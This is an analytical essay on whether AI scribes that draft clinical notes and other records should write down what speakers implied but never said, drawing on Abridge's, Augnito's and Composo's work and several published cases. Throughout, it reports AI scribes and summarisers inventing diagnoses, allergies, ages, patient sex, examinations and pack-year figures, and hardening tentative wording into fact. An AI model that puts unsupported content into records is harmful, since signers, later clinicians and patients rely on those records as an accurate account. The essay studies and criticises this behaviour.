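# Should an AI that writes records for someone infer what was implied but unsaid?

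## What is said, what is implied, and what a record is for

Software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now drafts clinical notes, police reports, meeting minutes, witness statements and case summaries. Each of these is a record, meaning a document that others later treat as the authoritative account of what someone said, found or decided. The software works from a source, which may be a recording, a transcript, an existing file or a combination. A person, the signer, then signs the draft and takes responsibility for it. People leave a good deal unsaid when they talk. The software can keep to the words they spoke and risk a useless or misleading record, or add what they evidently meant and risk recording something false.

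In a routine medical review, a doctor and a patient agree to continue the patient's dose of metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, and to keep monitoring HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Neither says "diabetes", but the word appears in the draft note. This example comes from *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, an August 2025 white paper by Abridge. The company makes an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

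The inference is probably right, because metformin is a first-line treatment for type 2 diabetes. But doctors also prescribe it for prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the diabetic range), polycystic ovary syndrome, and sometimes diabetes of pregnancy, according to *Patient-specific effects of metformin on the hepatic metabolism in adolescents*. A psychiatric guideline, *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis*, covers another use. The blood test doesn't prove that the patient has diabetes either. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, advises doctors who give metformin to people at high risk of diabetes to prescribe it for 6 to 12 months at first, check fasting glucose or HbA1c every three months, and stop if the drug has no effect. A doctor following that advice could have the same conversation as in Abridge's example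 with a patient who does not have diabetes.

Researchers who search health records for people with diabetes have faced the same problem and adopted strict rules. Nichols, Desai and colleagues (2012), in *Construction of a Multisite DataLink Using Electronic Health Records*, searched the data of 15.8 million members of 11 American health systems and counted a person as diabetic after a single dispensing of insulin. They did not count a person on the basis of metformin without a supporting diagnosis or laboratory result, because they wanted to avoid including people with prediabetes or polycystic ovary syndrome. Mnatzaganian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Sex disparities in the prevalence, incidence, and management of diabetes mellitus*, made the same exclusion in a study of 668,891 patients in Western Australia. A wrong label in one person's note can lead to the wrong treatment, whereas in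 these studies it made a total slightly wrong.

### How people convey what they do not say

The doctor and the patient can discuss a disease without naming it because both of them know about it. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of how this works in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He observed that conversation is normally a joint effort, and proposed a cooperative principle that speakers should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Under this principle he placed more specific maxims, including the maxims of quantity, by which a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, though Grice had some doubts about the "no more". A doctor who began every review by reminding the patient of the diagnosis would be giving too much information.

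In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. Barb has not said that she will miss the party, but Alan understands that she will, because her reply would otherwise have nothing to do with his question. If she added, "But I might be able to leave early," she would remove the implication without contradicting her first remark, which Grice called cancelling.

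Cancellation is a rough test of whether someone said a thing or only implied it. The doctor could have added "and with luck you will never get diabetes" without contradiction, so the doctor did not state the diagnosis. Barb was hinting at her absence, but the doctor, strictly speaking, was not hinting at diabetes, which both people in the room took for granted. The term "implied content" covers both what a speaker conveys without stating it and what listeners take for granted.

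Grice also listed what a hearer needs to work out an implication, including the words, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of these and assume the other does too. Software that drafts from a recording has the words and some of the context. The patient knows why she takes metformin, but the recording may show only that she takes it. Even a well-informed hearer can find several explanations that fit equally well, and Grice thought that what the speaker implied is then itself indeterminate.

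Grice's maxims also apply to the writer of a record. Under one of them, a speaker should not say anything he lacks adequate evidence for, and Grice saw that this can clash with the demand to be informative. In his example, a traveller wants to know where a friend lives, and his companion answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to help, but it is all the companion knows. Similarly, a note may list metformin without a reason because its writer lacks adequate evidence for one.

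### Five levels of support, three of severity

Abridge's white paper sets out a scale for grading each factual claim in a draft note against the transcript.

| Level of support | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | The transcript states the claim explicitly | The patient first names Prozac, then corrects it to Lexapro; the note has Lexapro |
| Reasonable inference | Nobody states it, but other readings are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently infer it | Talk of metformin and HbA1c; the note has "diabetes" |
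| Questionable inference | The reading is plausible, but so are others, and most clinicians would not feel confident | The metformin dose stays the same; the note has "blood sugar well controlled" |
| Unmentioned | The transcript neither states the claim nor gives grounds to infer it | Nobody brings up smoking; the note has "non-smoker" |
| Contradicted | The claim conflicts with the transcript | The patient reports chest pain; the note has "denies chest pain" |

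The examples about controlled blood sugar and smoking are hypothetical; the others are Abridge's.

A separate scale grades the harm that a claim without direct support could do if nobody corrected it. The harm is major if most clinicians would expect damage to the patient's care or see a real chance of substantial harm. It is moderate if some effect on care is plausible but substantial harm is unlikely, and minimal if the claim makes little or no difference. Abridge worries most about errors that affect treatment and are hard to spot, such as a slightly wrong dose.

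Both scales rest on what "most clinicians" would think, and Abridge concedes that clinicians may disagree about whether a given inference is reasonable. Its own example is open to doubt, because a reasonable inference requires that other readings be highly unlikely, and NICE's guidance describes a quite ordinary one. The label "diabetes" may well be safe for a man of seventy, but for a woman of twenty-five, polycystic ovary syndrome is a serious alternative, and the same conversation might belong one level lower. The patient's file would probably resolve the doubt, but the definitions compare a claim only with the transcript. Abridge also has a product to sell, and it uses such gradings in its own system for detecting and correcting claims. The scales are still useful because they separate two questions that the word "hallucination" combines: how good the evidence for a statement is, and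 how much it matters if the statement is wrong.

### "Their son": where the idea came from

Zachary Lipton, one of the white paper's writers, had already worked on the problem in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024). Two language models, GPT-4 and the smaller Alpaca-13B, summarised everyday dialogues. Two fact-checkers trained in linguistics then marked every passage that distorted the dialogue or lacked evidence in it. In one dialogue, Greg tells Betsy that he has to stay late at work, and they argue over who can collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4 wrote that Johnny was "their son", which neither speaker had said.

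The researchers called this kind of addition "circumstantial inference" and traced it to Grice's maxim of quantity, since speakers leave out what they both know. In a second example, Cameron calls Peyton "honey", and the summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter. The evidence for this is thin, because Greg had also called Betsy "honey", and she is presumably his wife.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained something that the dialogue contradicted or did not support. Circumstantial inference made up roughly 38% of the errors of GPT-4 and Alpaca combined, against 1% of the errors of BART, an older and smaller model. BART's mistakes were cruder, and many were slips such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the change in the type of error is still instructive. A model has to follow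 a conversation fairly well to work out what the speakers take for granted, and when it writes that down as fact, the result reads like good summarising. Automatic checkers had trouble with it as well. When ChatGPT judged whether summaries matched their dialogues, its balanced accuracy (on which guessing scores 50%) was 73% for the older models' summaries and 60% for those of GPT-4 and Alpaca.

Ferracane and colleagues thought that such an inference may be reasonable in casual conversation. They added that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk of blood sugar is more consequential than inferring a family tie.

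### What sets a record apart

If GPT-4 was wrong about Johnny, Betsy could see it at once, and the mistake would have no consequences. But whoever signs a record is responsible for every sentence in it, including those the software supplied. Later readers, such as another doctor, a court or an auditor, rely on the record without having been there, and they usually cannot ask the speakers what they meant. They also lack the shared knowledge that made it safe for the speakers to leave things out, so they may miss a premise that was obvious in the room. This is a reason to allow some inference.

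The difference between saying and implying also counts against inference, because writing an implication down as a statement changes what the speaker is responsible for. Suppose Barb only implied to Alan that she wasn't going to the party, but knew that she would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she may have misled Alan, but she did not lie about the party. A record that reads "Barb said she was not going" would attribute a lie to her.

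Records also spread. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening although he had never had diabetes. His doctors' practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health that drafts summaries of incoming documents for a member of staff to check. Around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, a summary from Annie entered his file. It listed type 2 diabetes, several drugs with doses, and chest pain from probable heart disease. The address on it was "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City. A health service representative said the member of staff had noticed the mistake and was working on a corrected version, but accidentally saved the original. The screening invitation presumably followed from that entry. The error was discovered because a nurse questioned the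 diagnosis during an unrelated blood test.

This is a single case, and the diagnosis was invented rather than inferred. But the word "diabetes" looked the same in this man's file as it would in the file of the patient on metformin. A later reader cannot tell whether a plain statement in a record rests on good evidence, a guess or nothing at all. The case also shows why severity needs its own scale, because the fictitious address was as baseless as the diagnosis but did no harm.

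A later test result can even make a wrong diagnosis look right. The BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* reports that doctors told Vicky Davies in October 2024 that she had type 2 diabetes, and later put her on the maximum dose of metformin. At her review in April 2025 she learned that she was not diabetic, and she assumed the drug had worked. Later that month she heard that her blood results might have been inaccurate. By then she had taken metformin for four months, with stomach trouble and dizziness. Her diagnosis was based on doubtful test results, and no AI was involved. Still, anyone who saw diabetes, metformin and a normal blood test in a record would probably make the same assumption.

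### Adding too much and leaving too much out

In record-keeping, an inference is a statement that the source does not make but gives some reason to believe, while a fabrication is one that the source gives no reason to believe. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) emphasizes this distinction for clinical notes. A reviewing prompt in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applies it by counting content as fabricated only if it is absent from the transcript and the context gives no reasonable ground for it. The same prompt has a further category, over-reach, for conclusions that go beyond the transcript in a way that changes the clinical meaning, such as when a note assumes a diagnosis the doctor was still considering. Some evidence for a statement therefore does not always justify recording it.

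The opposite error is omission, where the record leaves out something it needed from the source. *One note in three* (2026), a study of commercial scribes, describes a case in which a doctor asks about allergies, gets an answer and prescribes a drug, but the note doesn't mention allergies. Omissions are harder to catch than additions because a reviewer can check a doubtful sentence against the transcript, but has no sentence to check when something is missing. The title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* indicates that language models that check notes have the same weakness. A rule that penalised only additions could therefore appear to succeed while the notes became less useful.

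Where the patient's file is part of the source and already contains the diagnosis, the scribe in the metformin case has nothing to infer. Otherwise it has four options:

- State the inference: "Type 2 diabetes. Continue metformin, check HbA1c." This is the most readable note, and the one in which a mistake is hardest to see.
- Mark it: "Continue metformin (reason not stated; presumably diabetes)." Marking is any device that shows a reader that content is inferred or missing, whether a hedge, a bracket, a label or a link to the transcript. It helps only if the signer acts on it or if it survives when someone copies the note.
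- Leave it out: "Continue metformin, check HbA1c." Every word is true, but the next doctor has to guess at the reason, with less to go on than the scribe had.
- Ask the doctor, before signing, what the metformin is for. One word settles the matter while the doctor still remembers the patient. But people leave so much unsaid that a scribe which asked about all of it could take longer than writing the note by hand.

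## One stomach-pain consultation and the note an AI wrote from it

The strongest published case for letting an AI scribe write down what nobody said comes from Augnito, a company that sells such a scribe. BioSpectrum Asia reported on a 2025 agreement to install it throughout a hospital, for hundreds of clinicians. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, an April 2026 paper by Augnito's researchers, argues that the usual tests of AI-written notes count sound clinical reasoning as error. The paper includes a complete consultation and the note a language model wrote from it, so readers can check the argument against an example Augnito chose.

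### The case for inference

Augnito assumes that a clinical note interprets a consultation rather than just transcribing it. The writer turns everyday speech into medical terms, sums up normal findings in stock phrases, and often has to draw a diagnosis from incomplete evidence. The paper deals with SOAP notes, which have four parts: what the patient reports, what the doctor finds, the assessment and the plan. Doctors often form an assessment without saying it aloud. If a patient has burning pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen every day for six months, the doctor may never say "peptic ulcer disease" in the room, but *Beyond Literal Summarization* calls recording it as a working diagnosis "standard and necessary".

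A reviewer who accepts only explicit statements will mark that diagnosis as a hallucination. Augnito expects that developers who tune their models on such reviews will train them to leave out useful reasoning, and that hospitals relying on scores from those reviews will misjudge which products are fit to use.

Some reviews are this strict. *AgenticSum* (2026), which describes a system for summarising clinical documents, includes a checking prompt that rejects any statement requiring inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge. Read literally, the prompt would reject "lisinopril" in the note of a patient who said "Zestril", because recognising Zestril as a brand of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, takes medical knowledge. A review standard is strict if it counts unstated content as an error and lenient if it accepts reasonable inference. Augnito wants reviewers to adopt the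 lenient standard.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* sorts the claims in a note into five tiers to define what counts as reasonable. Tier 1 is direct statements, and tier 2 is paraphrases and swaps between brand and generic drug names. Tier 3 is inference, such as writing "likely" peptic ulcer disease for a patient with burning pain who takes antacids. A reviewer should accept claims in these first three tiers. Tier 4, which Augnito calls speculated overreach, and tier 5, contradiction, are hallucinations.

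Augnito defines a tier 4 claim as one with no inferential basis, so a claim with some basis, but too little, has no tier of its own. Abridge's support scale does have a level for such claims, questionable inference. In Augnito's example of overreach, the patient reports no family history and the note records a family history of diabetes. That is a contradiction, so the example doesn't show where overreach begins either.

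### Two judges and 100 consultations

Augnito had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 anonymised transcripts in cardiology, dermatology, family medicine and other specialties. Another language model, called the judge model, then listed the claims in each note and decided whether the transcript supported them. It did this under two sets of instructions.

Under the strict instructions, the judge had to mark as hallucinated anything nobody had directly stated. Under the lenient ones, it had to accept paraphrases, inferences a trained clinician would draw, and goals that fit a treatment the doctor had described. It could also accept stock phrases such as "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs were normal. For each claim, the system retrieved related entries from SNOMED CT (a dictionary of clinical terms), ICD-10 (the international classification of diseases) and lists of drug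 names. The judge had to search the facts from all four parts of the consultation for support. If it found none, it had to decide whether the claim was a reasonable inference, and it could call the claim hallucinated only if it was not. It always had to reject some things, including doses and durations with no equivalent in the transcript, and tests or procedures nobody had mentioned.

The judge flagged an average of 35.2% of claims under the strict instructions and 9.1% under the lenient ones. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. *Beyond Literal Summarization* concludes that the strict judge's extra flags came from the design of the test, not from bad notes.

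The paper tabulates fifteen claims for the stomach-pain consultation, and the two judges disagree about ten. Five of those ten are only changes of wording, such as "emesis" for vomiting. A judge could accept every synonym and still reject every inference, but Augnito did not try that rule. It also changed the instructions and added the medical reference material together. The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% therefore doesn't show how many of the strict judge's flags concerned real inferences, or how many of those inferences were sound.

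The closeness of the lenient judge's 9.1% to the humans' 10.4% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because they may have flagged different claims. They could disagree about anywhere from 1.3% of claims, if the humans also flagged everything the judge did, to 19.5%, if there was no overlap. *Beyond Literal Summarization* gives no claim-by-claim comparison that would narrow this range. It attributes the 1.3-point difference to normal variation between annotators, but it reports no measure of that variation and thanks only one doctor for checking the notes.

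Human reviewers may not provide a reliable standard. Suki, a rival scribe company, had reviewers score 84 paired notes in four specialties, and Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows* reports that they disagreed even about what counts as a hallucination. Suki is developing a new test, which gives it a reason to criticise existing ones. Still, an average from one group of annotators can't determine where inference should stop if another group would set a different limit.

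The order of the judge's questions matters too. Telling the judge to call a claim a hallucination only as a last resort will lower the hallucination rate whether the doubtful claims are good or bad. To show that the lenient judge still catches dangerous errors, *Beyond Literal Summarization* lists two claims that both judges rejected (a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, a group of drugs). Both are crude errors, and neither appears in the paper's printed note, where the errors are subtler.

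### The consultation beside the note

A man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for about three weeks, mostly after he eats. He has taken ibuprofen for his knee almost every day for six months, not always with food. The doctor presses on his abdomen, finds it tender, and orders blood tests and a breath test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen for now and starts a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid. When the patient asks if it is serious, the doctor replies that they will need to do some tests. The doctor never names a diagnosis.

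Most of the note is accurate, and a doctor could read it much faster than the transcript. It also contains additions of several kinds.

| Kind of addition | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The patient takes Zestril | "lisinopril" |
| Unnamed diagnosis | The doctor tests for a bacterium that can cause ulcers | "Peptic ulcer disease" and "gastroesophageal reflux disease" |
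| Observation nobody voiced | No remark on the patient's general state, and no vital signs | "Alert, in no acute distress" |
| Plan nobody made | Follow-up in four weeks, or sooner if needed | Also a possible specialist referral and endoscopy, and reassessment in 4–8 weeks |
| Hardened wording | Pain "sometimes" wakes him; he drinks wine "most evenings" | "frequently"; "nightly" |
| Number without a basis | He smoked for about fifteen years; nobody says how much | "15 pack-year history" |
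| Detail from outside the conversation | Nobody mentions his age | "54-year-old" |

Translation is the least troubling of these. "Retrosternal", meaning behind the breastbone, is a fair translation of pain that goes up into the chest, and a later reader loses nothing. But translation is safe only when the everyday phrase has one medical equivalent. Suki's chief medical officer, Kevin Wang, gave Fierce Healthcare the example of tuberculosis. A doctor may discuss an old infection with a patient in ordinary words, and the software must then choose between "latent" tuberculosis, which the patient still has in an inactive form, and tuberculosis that treatment has cleared. The two call for different medication.

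Medical knowledge does not, however, justify the stronger wording, such as changing "sometimes" to "frequently". The patient says that his father had stomach problems and mentions ulcers, and the note records a family history "significant for peptic ulcer disease". The doctor decides to stop the ibuprofen "for now", and the note says "Discontinue ibuprofen immediately." Each change is small, but several of them make an ulcer look more likely, so someone who has only the note will find the inferred diagnosis better supported than it was in the consultation.

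"In no acute distress" is probably true of a man who sits and describes his symptoms at length. But the lenient judge's rule allows the phrase only if vital signs are normal, and the transcript doesn't include any vital signs. *Beyond Literal Summarization* accepts the phrase anyway, on the ground that the patient had "normal vitals". If the man got worse that night, a later reader would take the phrase as the doctor's observation of how he had looked that day.

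### Two numbers

The clearest error is in the smoking history. SurvivorNet defines a pack-year as smoking a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for one year, so "15 pack-year history" is correct only if the patient smoked exactly a pack a day for the fifteen years he smoked. Half a pack a day would make the figure 7.5, and 27 cigarettes a day would make it about 20.

That last figure is the threshold in the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Lung Cancer* (2021), which advises a yearly scan for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years and who still smoke or have quit within the past 15 years. If the patient is 54 and quit ten years ago, as the note records, his eligibility depends on how much he smoked. Nobody asked him that, but anyone reading the note would conclude that he does not qualify.

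Nothing in the conversation supports the age in the note either. It may have come from the patient's file, which the doctor refers to during the visit, or anonymisation may have removed it from the transcript. If the model made it up, the error could affect whether the patient is referred for suspected cancer. The British Society of Gastroenterology's summary, *NICE guidelines on suspected cancer*, gives the English rule as amended in 2025. Doctors should refer people for suspected stomach or oesophageal cancer if they are 55 or over, have lost weight, and have upper abdominal pain, reflux or indigestion. This patient has lost a couple of pounds and has the pain, but the age in the note is one year below the threshold.

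Neither number is among the fifteen claims in Augnito's table, so it is unclear how the lenient judge treated them. "15 pack-year" looks so much like "fifteen years" that it could easily pass as a paraphrase.

### How good is the inferred diagnosis?

Augnito defends the diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease by pointing to the ibuprofen, the symptoms, the father's ulcers and the test for *H. pylori*. These are good reasons to suspect an ulcer, but they don't justify recording one as fact, because most people with this sort of pain don't have an ulcer.

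Dyspepsia is pain or discomfort in the upper stomach. The most accurate way to look for an ulcer is endoscopy, in which doctors pass a camera into the stomach. *Low Prevalence of Clinically Significant Endoscopic Findings in Outpatients with Dyspepsia* (Abdeljawad, Wehbeh and Qayed, 2017) reviewed 650 American outpatients who had an endoscopy for dyspepsia and reported significant findings, such as ulcers, cancers and narrowings of the gut, in only 10.2%. *Endoscopic Findings in Patients Presenting Dyspepsia* (AkbariRad, Firoozi and colleagues, 2025) reported ulcers in 7.2% of 743 patients in Iran. At the high end, *Functional Dyspepsia, Peptic Ulcer, and Helicobacter pylori Infection in a Rural Community* reported ulcers in 28.6% of 346 people with dyspepsia in rural South Asia, where *H. pylori* was very common, and many of those ulcers had already healed.

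A doctor's judgement improves on these figures, but not by much. *Peptic Ulcer Disease and H. pylori Infection* (McConaghy, Decker and Nair, 2023) gives a clinical impression of ulcer a positive likelihood ratio of 2.2, which means it multiplies the odds of an ulcer by 2.2. A starting probability of 7.2% corresponds to odds of about 0.078, which rise to 0.17, or a probability of about 15%. A starting probability of 28.6% rises to about 47%. This calculation is rough, and daily ibuprofen may put this patient's risk above the average, although a doctor's impression would presumably already take the ibuprofen into account. Even at 47%, an ulcer is slightly less likely than not, so "peptic ulcer disease" is at best a questionable inference on Abridge's scale.

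The consultation is much better evidence of what the doctor suspects than of what the patient has. A doctor who mentions ulcers, stops ibuprofen, prescribes something to protect the stomach lining and tests for *H. pylori* almost certainly has an ulcer in mind, so "Suspected peptic ulcer" would have been a reasonable inference. Augnito's *Beyond Literal Summarization* uses similarly careful wording elsewhere, with "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) in its table of tiers and references to working diagnoses in its argument. The printed note drops the qualification. Many doctors would supply it when they read an assessment, but a patient or an insurer may not. The evidence for reflux disease is thinner because the doctor never mentions reflux, although the burning in the chest and the advice not to lie down after eating both fit it.

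If an AI adds a tentative diagnosis to a record, a later AI summary may repeat it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had a language model rewrite a passage in each of 300 hospital admission records to include a possible diagnosis that the record did not contain. A second model then summarised each hospital stay. The added diagnosis appeared in about 25% of the summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in about 16% when it was not. For five other summarising models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries that included the diagnosis nearly always still presented it as uncertain, and standard quality scores did not detectably change.

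A doctor on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared in the summary, and the doctor thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. There is far more evidence for a suspected ulcer in Augnito's patient than there was for these diagnoses, so the experiment is a better guide to what may happen when a scribe adds a weakly supported diagnosis for completeness.

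### Plans and decisions

Medical knowledge can help an AI infer an unstated diagnosis, because a diagnosis is true or false of the patient whether or not anyone says it. But a plan exists only if someone makes it, so guidelines on what doctors should do about persistent stomach pain can't show that this doctor decided to do it.

The note nevertheless ends with advice to consider referral to a specialist and an endoscopy "if symptoms persist or alarm features develop". *Beyond Literal Summarization* accepts the referral as standard care under American and British guidelines. Its table leaves out the endoscopy, which the lenient judge should have rejected under the rule against procedures that nobody mentioned. The paper is inconsistent on this point elsewhere too. It defends a note that orders an HbA1c test for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes because it considers the order an obvious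 inference.

The borrowed guidance doesn't fit the patient very well either. McConaghy and colleagues list unintended weight loss among the alarm symptoms for which American and Canadian specialists recommend endoscopy at any age. The note records about two pounds of unintentional weight loss, then treats alarm features as something that may develop later. The doctor may have thought the loss too small to matter, especially as the patient attributed it to eating less, or may have overlooked it. A later reader of the note would gather that the doctor had weighed the alarm features and made a plan for them, but nobody had discussed them.

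The timing of the breath test is another weak point. According to McConaghy and colleagues, patients should stop proton pump inhibitors two weeks before the test because the drugs can make it less accurate. The doctor ordered the test and started the patient on one of these drugs in the same visit, without saying which should come first. The note repeats both instructions without comment, as a faithful record should. But it adds other guideline advice and leaves out the one reminder that might have changed the patient's care.

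Other inferred plans are safer. In the note, the plan for a positive test is to avoid treatment with penicillin, to which the patient is allergic. This is correct, and the drug combination that McConaghy and colleagues give as the recommended first choice contains no penicillin anyway. The inference repeats the warning in the allergy entry, but the doctor had not yet chosen a treatment.

One reply is that the doctor reads the draft and adopts its plan by signing it. This works if the doctor notices the added sentence and agrees with it. It would work better if the software presented the sentence as a suggestion that the doctor had to accept deliberately. In an April 2025 press release, Augnito (2025) announced a feature that goes some way towards this by listening to the consultation and suggesting questions for the clinician to ask. Asking how many cigarettes a day would have settled the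 pack-years in a few seconds.

### The harm of thin notes

Augnito is right that a note can fail by leaving too much out. *Medical errors in primary care clinics* describes a review of clinic records that found diagnostic errors in 3.6% of cases. In 61.9%, the reviewers could not tell whether the diagnosis was right, because the documentation was inadequate. A doctor who took over such a patient would have the same difficulty.

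But those records lacked supporting facts, not diagnoses. Some contained only the presenting problem or the diagnosis, with no history or examination, so the reviewers could not see what the conclusion was based on. An inferred diagnosis would not have helped them, because they needed the facts that someone had observed or reported at the time. An AI distorts those facts when it states them with more certainty than the consultation supported or invents numbers.

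The stomach-pain note also omits details, despite its length. It records the penicillin allergy but not that the reaction was a rash years ago. It lists the blood count but not that the doctor wanted it to check for anaemia. Neither of Augnito's judges would have caught these omissions, because both checked only the claims in the note.

An AI held to a strict standard can still write an assessment. "Upper abdominal pain while taking ibuprofen daily; testing for *H. pylori*, which can cause ulcers" uses only what the doctor and patient said, and it shows the next doctor what this one was considering. The AI can write this because the doctor explained the test to the patient. Augnito's argument is strongest when a doctor orders tests without explaining them, because a strict note will then have little in its assessment.

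### What doctors write without software

Augnito also argues that doctors conventionally sum up normal findings in standard phrases. This is true, but doctors sometimes sum up findings they never looked for. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 visits at two American teaching hospitals. Trained observers watched the examinations and recorded the conversations. The doctors thought the study was about how they used their time. Three of the original twelve withdrew when the researchers revealed its real purpose.

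The researchers compared two parts of each record with what had happened. The first was the review of systems, in which a doctor asks about symptoms in each part of the body. The typical record covered 14 systems, while the recording showed that five were discussed. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the records. Much of the shortfall came from a stock sentence saying that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. When they ignored that sentence, the figure rose to 54.2%. The second part was the physical examination, where observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems for which the record implied a visible action, such as listening to the lungs.

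Some of the unconfirmed examinations may have taken place. An observer could have missed a quick manoeuvre or a second visit to the bedside, and nine trainees from one programme can't represent the whole profession. But Berdahl and colleagues resolved doubtful cases in the doctors' favour when counting the systems in the review of symptoms. They suspected that text filled in automatically by the record system and American payment rules that had rewarded long notes since the 1990s were partly to blame.

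So comparing AI notes with perfect human notes would be unfair. But the doctors' unsupported entries were mostly in the parts of the record that mattered least to the visit. In 3 of 55 cases where patients came with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, the record described an abdominal or genital examination that observers had not seen. For examinations of the ears, nose and throat, the figure was 27 of 33. By contrast, the software's additions to the stomach-pain note include the diagnosis, the evidence for it and the plan.

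Doctors also know whether they listened to a patient's chest, even if they write the stock phrase out of habit. Software that works from a recording cannot distinguish a silent examination from one that never took place. If it adds a normal finding because notes usually include one, it copies the habit without the knowledge that sometimes justified the phrase.

Having a human scribe made little difference. Scribes helped with nearly all the records at one of the two hospitals. Berdahl and colleagues confirmed 36.7% of the symptom review and 53.6% of the examination in visits with a scribe, compared with 40.1% and 52.8% in visits without one. The trainee and a senior doctor both signed each note, and either could have corrected it before signing.

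## Three commercial scribes given the same 142 consultations

Augnito chose its own example, and a single note can't show how often scribes add things they shouldn't. *One note in three*, from August 2026, covers 565 notes. Its four researchers work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they identify only as Scribes A, B and C. Composo has no scribe of its own, but evidence that scribes need checking suits its business.

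### From 13,678 complaints to 618

Fifty-seven of the consultations are recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 are simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 are scenarios the researchers wrote, most of which include planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribes B and C received audio. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats. None of the three had the patient's file, so the conversation was their only source.

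Claude Opus 5, a language model, checked every note against its transcript twelve times. Eleven passes each covered one type of failure, such as a wrong dose or an invented fact, and the twelfth covered anything else. The model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and a second model, GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each of these 5,898, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, 31.3% of the total.

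The two refuting models had instructions to reject any complaint about a paraphrase, a normal convention, a clinically immaterial point or a "justified clinical inference", and to reject any complaint they were unsure about. They would probably have rejected a complaint about the word "diabetes" in Abridge's metformin example. The 618 findings therefore can't show how often scribes make reasonable inferences.

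The 618 findings also include duplicates, because several passes could find the same mistake. When a model grouped all the findings that a single correction would fix, it counted about 265 distinct errors. A cruder method gave between 352 and 529. The duplicates don't affect the 31.3%, which is a share of notes.

### What the scribes wrote when the conversation didn't settle the matter

*One note in three* groups its findings by type of mistake. The last two columns of this table instead show what evidence the conversation contained and whether the patient's file would have helped.

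| What happened | Findings | Example | Evidence in the conversation | Would the patient's file have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note supplies a name or sex | 93 | The name is inaudible; the note has "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand | Usually none: fabrication | Yes |
| "Yesterday" becomes a date | 44 | Pain that "started yesterday" began on "August 9, 2026" | Some: inference | The date of the visit would be enough |
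| A telephone history becomes an examination | 42 | The doctor says they cannot examine the patient; the note has a physical examination that describes the rash | Contradicts the note | No |
| A planned test becomes a completed one | 32 | Reception has yet to arrange a heart tracing (ECG); the note has it done that day | Contradicts the note | Probably not |
| A retracted splint becomes treatment | 11 | The doctor changes their mind about a splint; the note has it applied | Contradicts the note | No |
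| An inaudible answer becomes an allergy | 1 of 111 on allergies and drugs | Nobody can hear the patient's answer; the note has an aspirin allergy | None: fabrication | Perhaps, if the file lists allergies |
| The note drops a spoken diagnosis | 53 | The doctor names gastroenteritis; the note has no diagnosis | States it outright: omission | No |

Only the dates are clearly inferences. A scribe that knows when a visit took place can work out which date "yesterday" refers to, so that a later reader doesn't have to. The scribes in this study counted back from the day the researchers ran the consultation, which is a problem with the test more than with the products. The refuting models rated only 2 of the 44 findings as highly important. A separate group of 21 findings, from two consultations, is more worrying. In one of these, "last December" became December 2025, although that year didn't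 fit the age the patient had given.

Most of the invented identities had no basis in the consultation. Several notes described a patient as female from the first line, though nobody had mentioned the patient's sex. Another patient gave his name as John Smith, and the note called him "a 32-year-old woman". A careful inference would have been better here, because the name is good evidence that the patient is a man. The researchers concluded that the products fill gaps with invented details when they could flag the gaps instead. But the researchers didn't count how often a product did flag a gap, so the study doesn't show how typical this behaviour is.

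The aspirin allergy was potentially the most dangerous of these fabrications. The patient had come about chest pain, and aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack. A doctor who believed the note might withhold the aspirin. The doctor in the consultation did ask about allergies, but that gives no reason to expect a "yes", let alone a particular drug.

In the telephone consultations, the clinical details may well be accurate, but the notes are wrong about who observed them. If a scribe moves a patient's description of a rash to the examination section, it reads as the doctor's observation. A silent examination can't explain the error, because the transcripts of the ten consultations behind these findings made clear that no examination had taken place. Scribe C similarly listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the vital signs, and also changed it from 37°C to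 13.7°C.

Some notes recorded possibilities as decisions. Besides the tests wrongly recorded as done, one note listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them. A later reader might look for a test result that doesn't exist, or think the patient had taken both drugs.

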